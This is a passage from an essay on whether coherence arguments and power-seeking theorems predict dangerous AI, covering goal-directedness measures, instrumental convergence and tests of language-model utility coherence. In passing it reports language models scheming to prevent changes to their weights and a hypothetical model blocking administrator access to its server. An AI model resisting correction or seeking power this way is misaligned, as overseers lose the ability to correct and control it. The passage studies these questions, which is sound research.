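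## When calling something a utility maximiser says anything about its behaviour

Even if the coherence argument worked and every capable AI system came to satisfy the VNM axioms, we might still know almost nothing about what such a system would do. As Grace accepted, every behaviour maximises some utility function. The constant function fits any behaviour, though one could dismiss it as a trick because it expresses no preferences. In his 2018 essay, Shah showed that for any system, there is also a utility function that ranks what the system actually does above everything else.

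### The robot that only twitches

Imagine we connect a robot's motors to a random number generator, so that it jerks about until it breaks down. Call the full record of what happens a history. Give a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to all the others. The robot gets a utility of 1, which is the highest possible, so it maximises utility.

The same recipe works for systems that respond to their surroundings. We list what the system would do after every possible sequence of events, and award a point for each step at which it follows the list. If some actions end the process early, a system could collect more points by departing from the list once and carrying on for longer, so we award no points after the first departure.

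This robot is different from one whose goal is to twitch as much as possible, which would have a reason to protect its power supply and stop people from switching it off. Shah's robot has no such reason, because if it breaks down on Tuesday, the histories with a utility of 1 are the ones in which it does.

The VNM axioms can't exclude the recipe, because they don't limit what counts as an outcome. Shah later asked us to suppose that an AI was in a deterministic universe that it could predict perfectly. It would presumably be no less dangerous there than in ours. But it would never face a gamble, so independence and continuity wouldn't constrain its choices, and satisfying the axioms would mean only that it ranked outcomes consistently. It would be very odd if that alone made it dangerous.

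Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs to choose between, but a ranking needs only ten entries. A utility function with ten numbers, one for each outcome, determines the choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The theorem allows any ten numbers, and whether the system is dangerous depends on which numbers they are.

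The fact that a system can be represented as a utility maximiser does not by itself imply that it pursues goals. Shah later said that reinforcement learning would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems. He also expects a system that contains an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function that fits inside a system must be fairly simple, and simple functions seem particularly likely to lead to goals. So his objection applies to inferring goals from the representation alone, and much less to inferring them from a utility function inside the system.

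One defender of the coherence argument replied that training would not produce a robot like this. Developers score systems on results, and a system that runs in circles gets low scores, so training would remove any tendency to do so. This is a good reason to expect goals, but it depends on a premise about training rather than coherence. Others read the coherence argument as claiming instead that a system which already pursues goals must maximise utility. The twitching robot is not a counterexample to that claim, but we can't apply the argument without first knowing which systems pursue goals.

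### Limiting what utilities can be about

A natural fix is to let utilities depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how it came about. The pizza customer who pays for three swaps is then not maximising utility if they prefer having more money, because they finish with the same slice and less money.

The theorem works equally well for states and for whole histories, so the restriction to states needs some other justification. The restriction also excludes things that people care about, such as keeping a promise or, in Byrnes's example, humans remaining in control at every stage. It may not exclude the robot, because a complete snapshot of the world includes the time on the clock and the angle of each of the robot's joints. A utility function over states can therefore still reward having the left arm up at five past twelve. For this reason, Shah doubted that the restriction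 would help unless we describe states coarsely, using only features that humans care about. Choosing those features is then a large part of the argument.

A critic of Shah answered that the choice is usually easy, because limited resources are everywhere. A bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and we can ask whether it gets as much food as it could for the energy it spends. It might not, so the claim that it is efficient could be false. Shah agreed that the necessary assumptions are often obvious for a particular system. He was objecting to the abstract argument, which assumes only that the system is intelligent. Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examined the same disagreement and concluded that Shah was broadly right, though the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it. Ngo later lost confidence in the essay's two definitions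 but kept its general conclusion.

We could instead require utilities to be about the future, as Byrnes's talk of "caring about the future" suggests. The coherence argument still has force if an agent cares about many future moments, or about a total that builds up over time, rather than a single final moment. It loses force when the agent cares more about its present action than about everything the action leads to.

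This rules out describing a robot as valuing each twitch for its own sake, but it still allows some strange descriptions. In a deterministic world, the robot's twitching leads to one exact arrangement of air molecules a year from now. If that arrangement has a utility of 1 and all others have 0, the robot is a perfect maximiser. There is also a risk of circularity. If "coherent" comes to mean "good at bringing about future outcomes", then coherent systems pursue goals by definition.

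### Asking for a simple description

The utility function over air molecules is extremely complicated, and nobody could write it down without first finding out what the robot will do. One reply to Shah builds on this by counting a system as goal-directed only if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot just as well as a far longer one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the movement with the highest utility. By contrast, someone who knows only that a chess program is trying to win can predict a lot about its play without reading its code.

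*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) mentions a related approach by Vanessa Kosoy, which gives simpler reward functions a higher prior probability.

One drawback of this repair is that the answer depends on who is predicting. Many people who know little about computers best predict what their laptop will do by imagining that it wants something, and Shah pointed out that they have no reason to fear a laptop takeover. One reply was that a mouse is goal-directed too, and nobody fears mice. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as the maximiser in our best model of it becomes more powerful. That seems reasonable, but it means that goal-directedness alone isn't the warning sign. Using the length of computer programs as the standard would limit disagreement between observers to a fixed amount that depends on their programming languages.

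A more practical difficulty is that we may have to work out how a system will behave before we can tell whether the maximiser model predicts it well. If we can work that out, we could probably check directly whether the system will deceive us.

A system that follows simple rules doesn't necessarily have a goal either. One commenter argued that a system which responded arbitrarily to every history would need an impossibly large table of responses. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 observations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real systems must therefore follow shorter rules, which excludes nearly all the behaviour that Shah's recipe allows. But "do whatever the random number generator gives you" is a short rule, so requiring short rules doesn't exclude the twitching robot.

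### Asking what the system would do otherwise

Shah's recipe also relies on counting a system's own actions as part of the outcome. The critic who pointed to limited resources also argued that the recipe works less well once we specify everything the system would do in other situations, which engineers can often find out. Suppose a parcel can arrive today, tomorrow or never, and we know which lottery the parcel program would choose from every possible pair of lotteries over those three outcomes. Its choices might follow the pattern Allais described, and then no utility function over those outcomes would fit.

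Asking what the program would do in other situations can also distinguish between two goals. If the program has always sent its van by the north road, "deliver the parcel" and "use the north road" explain its record equally well. Once the north road closes, a program with the first goal sends the van by another route, while a program with the second keeps it waiting at the barrier.

Shah conceded that calling a system a maximiser is not vacuous if we know how it would behave in other situations. He said he might have to change his essay's title to deny only that coherence arguments imply AI risk, but he thought the essay would be essentially the same. If we know only that a future AI will be intelligent, we don't know what it would do in other situations. We would have to learn that from its design, training or behaviour, and any argument for danger would then rest on what we had learned.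 That seems right to me about the abstract argument, but it doesn't rule out arguments about particular systems.

### Agents and devices

Researchers have built formal definitions on both simple descriptions and behaviour in other situations. We can apply them to a system without assuming it satisfies the VNM axioms.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system takes the best action for that goal most of the time. The paper starts with equal probability on each kind of description, then uses Bayes' rule to update on what the system does.

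Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons as the candidate goals. The device rules could depend only on the system's last move and what was in front of it. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, at odds of hundreds of millions to one. A system that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, at odds of more than 900 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when the shortest route took 36, but was still classified as an agent, at odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. They explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. A system that moved at random for 100 steps was difficult to explain as either a device or an agent, with a 92% probability of being a device.

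Another system headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. None of the four goals explains that path on its own, so the system looks more like a device if each agent description allows only one goal. When the researchers allowed the goal to change occasionally, the system looked much more like an agent than a device. This definition can therefore recognise goal pursuit in a system with no single fixed goal.

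Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the observer's assumptions. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the room near this temperature". AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. This network only reacts, but it may be classed as an agent because describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. If device descriptions are penalised for computing time but agent descriptions are not penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent, so the researchers suggest an extra penalty on agent descriptions.

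### Adapting to a changed world

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does the job perfectly, so the method might mistake it for an agent. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

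In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, it will start to choose left when the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give it enough trials to learn this. It will do the same if they keep the cheese on the right 90% of the time but make the floor so slippery that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time.

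In a further experiment, the experimenters separate the mouse's goal from its means by stopping its position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained network, because its weights no longer change. They count humans as agents partly because we can tell a human what has changed. By that standard, a language model with fixed weights would presumably pass too if it revised its plans after reading about a change.

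Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof still assumes that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation. Under weaker conditions, the method can find an agent's decisions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. A clumsy system can have a goal too, so the paper makes a separate prediction for each level of success the system could achieve. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so it assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. The score is the best-fitting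 prediction's average gain in log probability over random guessing.

Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it with probability p. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of p, while a random guess gives each direction one half. The score is therefore:

G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

At 90%, this is −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693, or about 0.37. The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

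| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score (nats per choice) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

If the mouse makes ten choices and goes to the cheese in nine of them, a value of 0.37 means that the prediction based on the goal makes that sequence about 40 times as probable as random guessing does.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such cases a negative score. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

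If the twitching robot picks each movement with equal probability, it scores zero for reaching the door or for any other goal. But a robot that repeats one fixed pattern of twitches gets the highest possible score if we allow utility functions over its movements, as does every system that always responds to the same situation in the same way. This is Shah's recipe again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by scoring systems on goals about things other than their own actions, such as where they end up. For the same reason, they think we would learn little by scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes.

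### What is left to the choice of candidate goals

The score therefore depends on which goals we test. If the mouse is trying to reach a warm corner and we test only for cheese, it may look aimless. So MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none.

In their experiments, the researchers computed the best possible behaviour for goals of different sizes in a grid with a cliff along one edge. With a single goal square, this behaviour scored 37.8 when measured against that goal. With three goal squares it scored only 16.8, because three squares are easier to reach by accident than one. The researchers then searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, and the score stayed between about 32 and 35 however many goal squares there were. The system always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as though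 those were its only goal. Someone who saw only its behaviour would probably attribute a narrower goal to it than the one it was optimal for.

A system's means can also look like its ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. For example, if a trading program can affect next year's profits only through this year's capital, it will look at least as goal-directed towards capital as towards profits.

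Xu and Rivera start from a range of reward functions instead of naming particular goals. They compare how many times more likely a system's behaviour would be if it came from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than if the behaviour itself were chosen at random. They also consider sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states and so should favour systems that look further ahead. They estimate these ratios by training classifiers. In artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the system tended to stay where it was, which optimised systems did less often.

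They also trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on one randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others got feedback on every token. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal activity to distinguish the two groups, and it could also do this on a second set of problems. But feedback on one random token gives a model no obvious reason to plan further ahead, so the classifier may be detecting how a model was trained rather than what goal it has.

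Researchers can also choose the goal themselves and tell the system what it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* measures how often the agent finishes at a given goal state, and what share of its steps are among the best available for getting there. An agent that takes eight good steps out of ten scores 80% on the second measure. The two wrong steps might come from a lack of skill or from some other aim, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

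Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that these difficulties can't be fixed, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We can always add another detail to the goal, and there is no general way to tell whether the mouse has the more detailed goal or the less detailed one. Goals are even harder to identify when there are other agents. If two mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculations needed to allow for this grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

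Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That is true, but the score isn't a matter of taste, since two people who agree on the candidate goals and the situations will calculate the same number. We can also test many of the finer distinctions between goals by changing the situation, for example by swapping one piece of cheese for another. The distinctions worth testing are the ones that affect what we need to predict. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to the server that holds its weights. It might want to keep control of its weights, or only to finish a task without interruption. Either goal would lead it to block access halfway through the task, so a test would have to check whether it still blocks access after the task is finished.

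## Whether seeking power requires a maximiser

The language model that keeps administrators off its server under either of its two possible goals is an example of instrumental convergence, in which different final goals make the same means useful. Bostrom's list of such means includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Later writers have grouped most of these as kinds of power. If instrumental convergence holds, we can predict some of what an AI will do without knowing its final goals. Many arguments for AI risk depend on this inference, so it matters whether it works only for VNM maximisers.

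### Counting goals

We need a way to count goals before we can say that something is useful for most of them. Suppose a system can stop now, which leads to outcome A, or continue and then pick B, C or D. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, and A comes first in six of them. A system that always takes its favourite outcome therefore stops under six rankings and continues under the other 18, or three-quarters of the total.

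We can also start with any ranking that has A on top and swap A with B, C or D. Each swap gives a ranking that makes the system continue, so for every ranking that makes it stop, three make it continue.

Systems that aren't maximisers can give the same fraction. Suppose a system picks at random between its two highest-ranked outcomes. A is one of the two in 12 of the 24 rankings, and the system picks it half the time in those 12, so it stops in a quarter of cases.

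| What the system does | How often it continues |
|---|---|
| Takes its favourite outcome | 3/4 |
| Picks at random between its two favourites | 3/4 |
| Takes its least favourite outcome | 3/4 |
| Picks any of the four outcomes at random | 3/4 |
| Tosses a coin between stopping and continuing | 1/2 |
| Always stops | 0 |

The systems in the first four rows distinguish between outcomes only by their rank. Over all 24 rankings, such a system chooses each of the four outcomes equally often, and three of them require it to continue, so it continues in three-quarters of the rankings. A system with preferential gaps gives the same result if it picks at random among the outcomes it doesn't rank below any other, and if we count every way of exchanging the outcomes. The coin-tosser differs because it chooses between two moves, one of which is stopping, instead of between outcomes. The three-quarters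 figure therefore comes from treating the outcomes symmetrically, which a system can do without maximising.

### From optimal systems to redirectable ones

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this result for environments with a finite number of states. Their result covers optimal policies, which are ways of acting that collect as much reward as possible. They define a state's power as, roughly, how well an optimal system could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. For example, suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A system stuck in a shutdown state gets 1/2 per step on average. A system that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

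"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a theorem about systems that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. If shutdown is a dead end and the system could settle in some other state instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least as many of these assignments as accepting it is. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, because a player who survives can still reach thousands of different endings and a player who dies can reach only one. This is true even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

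This definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The move to the more powerful position is best for only a third of random reward functions, because for the others it is a detour. They also warn that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner later argued that a trained network need not pursue its reward, which makes it even harder to apply the results to trained systems.

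Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption of optimality. They treat a decision-maker as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or the reward that developers use in training. The procedure is retargetable if every setting that makes it favour stopping can be changed, by swapping outcomes, into others that make it favour continuing. If each setting that favours stopping has n such counterparts, shared with no other, the settings that favour continuing outnumber those that favour stopping by at least n to one. In the four-outcome example, n is three.

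Many kinds of system meet this condition. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for systems that maximise utility, minimise it, accept any option above a threshold, or choose better options more often than worse ones. A system that always stops doesn't meet it, because no setting changes what it does.

It matters a great deal whether the system chooses between actions or final outcomes. Suppose a character in a video game has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A system that picks moves at random will choose one of the other four 80% of the time, and the character will die. A system that picks a final outcome at random and then works out how to reach it will usually climb down the ladder, because most outcomes require the character to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.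 Driving to a random destination doesn't require a preference about where to go, but it does require knowing how to get there.

Turner and Tadepalli use the same idea to explain why a tendency to seek power may not show while AI systems are weak. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so changing its rewards could not make it leave. An algorithm that explores further might find a sword in another room. It would then stay in the first room only if its reward function gave the key there a higher value than the sword. If the two values were swapped, it would go and get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, since developers want methods that work for many tasks. That seems plausible, but the same flexibility would let developers aim at outcomes that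 require little power. The theorem counts the possible settings and doesn't predict which ones developers will use.

### What breaks the symmetry

Suppose training gives a system a preference for stopping when its operators ask. It then ranks the outcome in which it stops as asked first, so it stops, and it can still be a perfect VNM maximiser. This is consistent with the theorems, which imply only that most of the systems we could get by exchanging outcomes in its ranking would continue. If half of all systems had this preference and the rest had random rankings, the share that continued would fall from 75% to 37.5%. Proposals for making AI accept shutdown are meant to create this kind of asymmetry.

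Thorstad similarly objects that a system that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though a different arrangement of the same numbers would make it resist. Turner and colleagues accept that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some arrangements more likely than others. But they reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. If they are right, the argument for danger depends on how hard it is to train the right preferences into a system, which we can't determine by counting arrangements.

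Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we divide the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a system can move between but never leave. If stopping led to nine such states instead of one, a system with a random ranking of all 12 outcomes would continue in only three cases out of 12. So either we could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland, or a sophisticated system would see that the dream states are much the same and value them similarly. The second answer is surely better, but it means that we can't treat all rankings as equally likely. We must first know which differences between outcomes the system cares about. Shah's doubts about utility functions over states led to the same requirement.

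### What we can predict without knowing the goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) wanted a version of the claim that assumes less about goals and environments than the earlier theorems. In his model, a system moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and its power at any point consists of the lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about from there. Its utility function is random: no outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility, and no range of utility functions has zero probability. He excludes only systems that are indifferent between all outcomes.

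Tarsney finds some truth in the claim. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random expected utility maximiser is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the available lotteries in every direction, the maximiser is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival often increases power in this sense. With some idealisation, a system that survives can do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had been destroyed. Free information also never reduces a system's power, because the system can ignore it.

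But most real choices involve giving up one ability to get another, and then the goals matter. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the system can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. Which position is better depends on whether the system is easy or hard to please:

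| The system's utilities | Best expected utility if it can rule out an outcome | Best expected utility if it can boost an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A system whose goal is met by every outcome but one will favour positions that protect against that outcome, while a system whose goal is met by only one outcome will favour positions that make that outcome more likely. Tarsney uses such cases to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what maximisers with random goals will tend to choose. Predicting their choices requires knowing more about the process that produced their goals.

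The claim is more predictive for a system with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an expected utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. This case is important if Byrnes is right that one AI will become dominant. DragonGod expected many competing AI systems instead. In that world, seeking power is riskier and closes off other options, so Tarsney thinks the claim may predict little.

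An agent can also have power in his sense without taking any from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and would all go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power threatens another's only if they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Random desires and later choices

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He also imagines an AI with random desires, but lets it have desires about its own actions as well as their results. He assumes that it is equally likely to value any outcome above or below the average, and that its desire for one outcome is independent of its desire for another. In a single choice between two acts, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either.

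This is compatible with the four-outcome example. If continuing led to a random draw between B, C and D, the system would be just as likely to prefer stopping as continuing. Continuing has an advantage only because the system can then choose among the three. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. With some further assumptions, he also finds a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

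He doesn't find a general bias towards survival or resources. His example is an AI that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Only one of the 11 possible plans takes the safe option in the first round. An AI with random desires will probably start by playing, even though this may kill it, because most of the plans it might like best begin that way.

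Tarsney and Gallow seem to disagree about survival because they consider different choices and describe outcomes differently. In Gallow's game, the safe option keeps the AI alive but gives it no further choices. Tarsney counts an AI that survives and does nothing as getting the same result as one that is destroyed. Gallow's AI might care about the difference, in which case surviving can't give it every outcome that being destroyed would. Tarsney accepts that if an agent has preferences about actions, he can't predict any of its choices with certainty. He still expects an agent with unknown preferences to lean towards power, because he thinks a basic aversion to seeking power is no more likely than a basic attraction to it. But training could easily make one more likely than the other.

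### What power is worth

Gallow and Thorstad both object that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that even the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

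Suppose the utility of each outcome in the four-outcome example is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If continuing doesn't itself lower the maximiser's utility, it continues 75% of the time. If continuing lowers its utility by 0.25, perhaps because it must deceive its operators and dislikes doing so, this falls to about 50%. With a reduction of 0.5, it falls to about 27%. To predict what the system will do, we now need to know how strongly it prefers one outcome to another, whereas the ranking was enough when continuing didn't lower its utility.

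Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe requires a stronger claim still, that an AI would want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, and compare them to states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rival states, and may care at least a little about the people in them. These objections apply equally to VNM maximisers and to less consistent systems. A maximiser would leave people in charge if it gave human control a high enough utility, as Byrnes's paperclip example showed.

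### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected capable AI to protect its goals, because an AI that wants paperclips, for example, will make fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an AI to protect its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. If an AI wants paperclips in the morning and stamps in the afternoon, and makes each while it wants them, it never neglects the goal it has at the time.

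One commenter on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that an AI may judge the whole future by its present values. At eleven o'clock, the AI in the example could work out that switching to stamps will mean five fewer hours of paperclip production, and prevent the switch. The commenter expects people to build AI of this kind because humans are roughly like this, current AI systems seem to be a bit like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that isn't. This reply gives up the claim that rationality alone requires goal preservation and relies instead on a forecast that AI systems will, in Byrnes's terms, care about the future.

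Gallow's results depend on the same assumption. He considers an AI that can either keep its desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires, which will make it take the first prize. It judges all three possible results by its current desires. If each result is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires two-thirds of the time, because two of the three results require keeping them. Gallow thinks goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he doesn't think it makes catastrophe the likely outcome.

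### Evidence from trained systems

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) found strong conceptual arguments that some AI systems would seek power, but limited experimental evidence and no public example of a system seeking power for misaligned goals. Some early experiments had found that larger language models, and those with more training on human feedback, more often expressed a wish to gain power or avoid shutdown. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Several said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

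Since that assessment, language models have schemed to prevent changes to their weights. These cases show that a trained system can act as the convergence claim predicts, but they don't test the theorems, which are about how common such behaviour is across many possible goals. To test them, researchers could train many copies of a system, with the same rewards assigned to different outcomes in each copy, and count how many learn to avoid shutdown without being directly rewarded for it. They would also have to rule out Salamon's explanation, that models resist because they have read about AIs that do.

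There is better evidence that some trained systems can be redirected. Changing what the late o3 checkpoint believed about its grader reversed its usual choice between keeping and breaking a promise. Turner and Tadepalli's condition requires roughly this when there are two options. But neither choice gave the model more power, so the result supports one of their premises, not their conclusion.

### How much of the maximiser each result uses

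| Argument | Assumption about how the system chooses | Assumption about its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | It acts optimally for a reward function | Every reassignment of the rewards counts equally |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Exchanging outcomes in its settings redirects it | Every such exchange counts equally |
| Tarsney | It maximises expected utility | Its utility function is random and favours no outcome in advance |
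| Gallow | It maximises expected utility | Its desires are random and independent, and may be about its own acts |
| Reply to the timing objection | It can foresee a change in its goals and prevent it | It judges the future by its present values |

Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it. His strongest result seems to require only weaker assumptions. The proof starts with the best lottery available in the weaker position. The stronger position offers the same lottery with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. Any system with a consistent ranking of lotteries will choose the stronger position if it always prefers better odds of better outcomes and can stick to its plan. Someone who chooses as Allais described can meet these conditions while violating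 the independence axiom.

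## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Tarsney's strongest result requires a system that ranks lotteries consistently. Researchers can test how closely a language model meets this condition by giving it thousands of choices and looking for contradictions. Their findings seem to conflict, largely because they set the models different tasks. A model can rank a fixed list of outcomes with few contradictions and still contradict itself when researchers improve one of the outcomes or ask for the same judgement in another form.

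### Ranking a fixed list

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which outcome the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices:

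1. They put each question to the model in both orders, usually ten times each, and recorded how often it chose each outcome.
2. They gave every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The idea is that the model draws a utility from each of the two curves and picks the outcome with the higher one.
3. They adjusted the means and variances until the predicted frequencies came as close as possible to the observed ones.
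4. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. So after each fit they chose new pairs whose means were close and which had appeared in few comparisons, then fitted again.
5. They checked the result on choices they had held back.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a horse has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the horse 84% of the time.

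The fitted utilities predicted held-back choices better for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, for the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%. Random choices would give a probability of 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. Across the 28 fits, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

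Models often give different answers to the same question, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't make them irrational. A model may have one ranking and make occasional errors, which is roughly the assumption behind the bell curves. Or its ranking may vary. It might answer each question as a randomly picked director from the board that votes in cycles. Every answer would then come from a consistent ranking, but the model's most frequent answers would form a cycle. So researchers have to decide how often a model must choose something before they call it a preference, and what counts as a contradiction.

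The evidence on completeness is weaker. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, which the answer format didn't let the models express directly, so they average the two orders and count the pair as 50–50. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But a model with a preferential gap might answer the same way. Researchers could distinguish indifference from a preferential gap by slightly improving one option, as with the egg and the album.

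### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) thought that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices was too easy a test, so in *Incoherent Values?* they checked whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a decent generator to a kayak should also prefer a good generator to the kayak. If it chooses the kayak over the good generator, but the good generator over the decent one, its preferences are circular.

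They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. They discarded sets whose order was doubtful, which left 100 outcomes. Each model then chose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. For each outcome and alternative, this gives a seven-point curve of how often the model chose the outcome as it got better. There are 3,000 curves per model, and a curve passes if that rate never falls as the outcome improves.

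Across 16 models, an average of 59.5% of curves passed, with scores ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. A model tested with reasoning on and off counts as two models.

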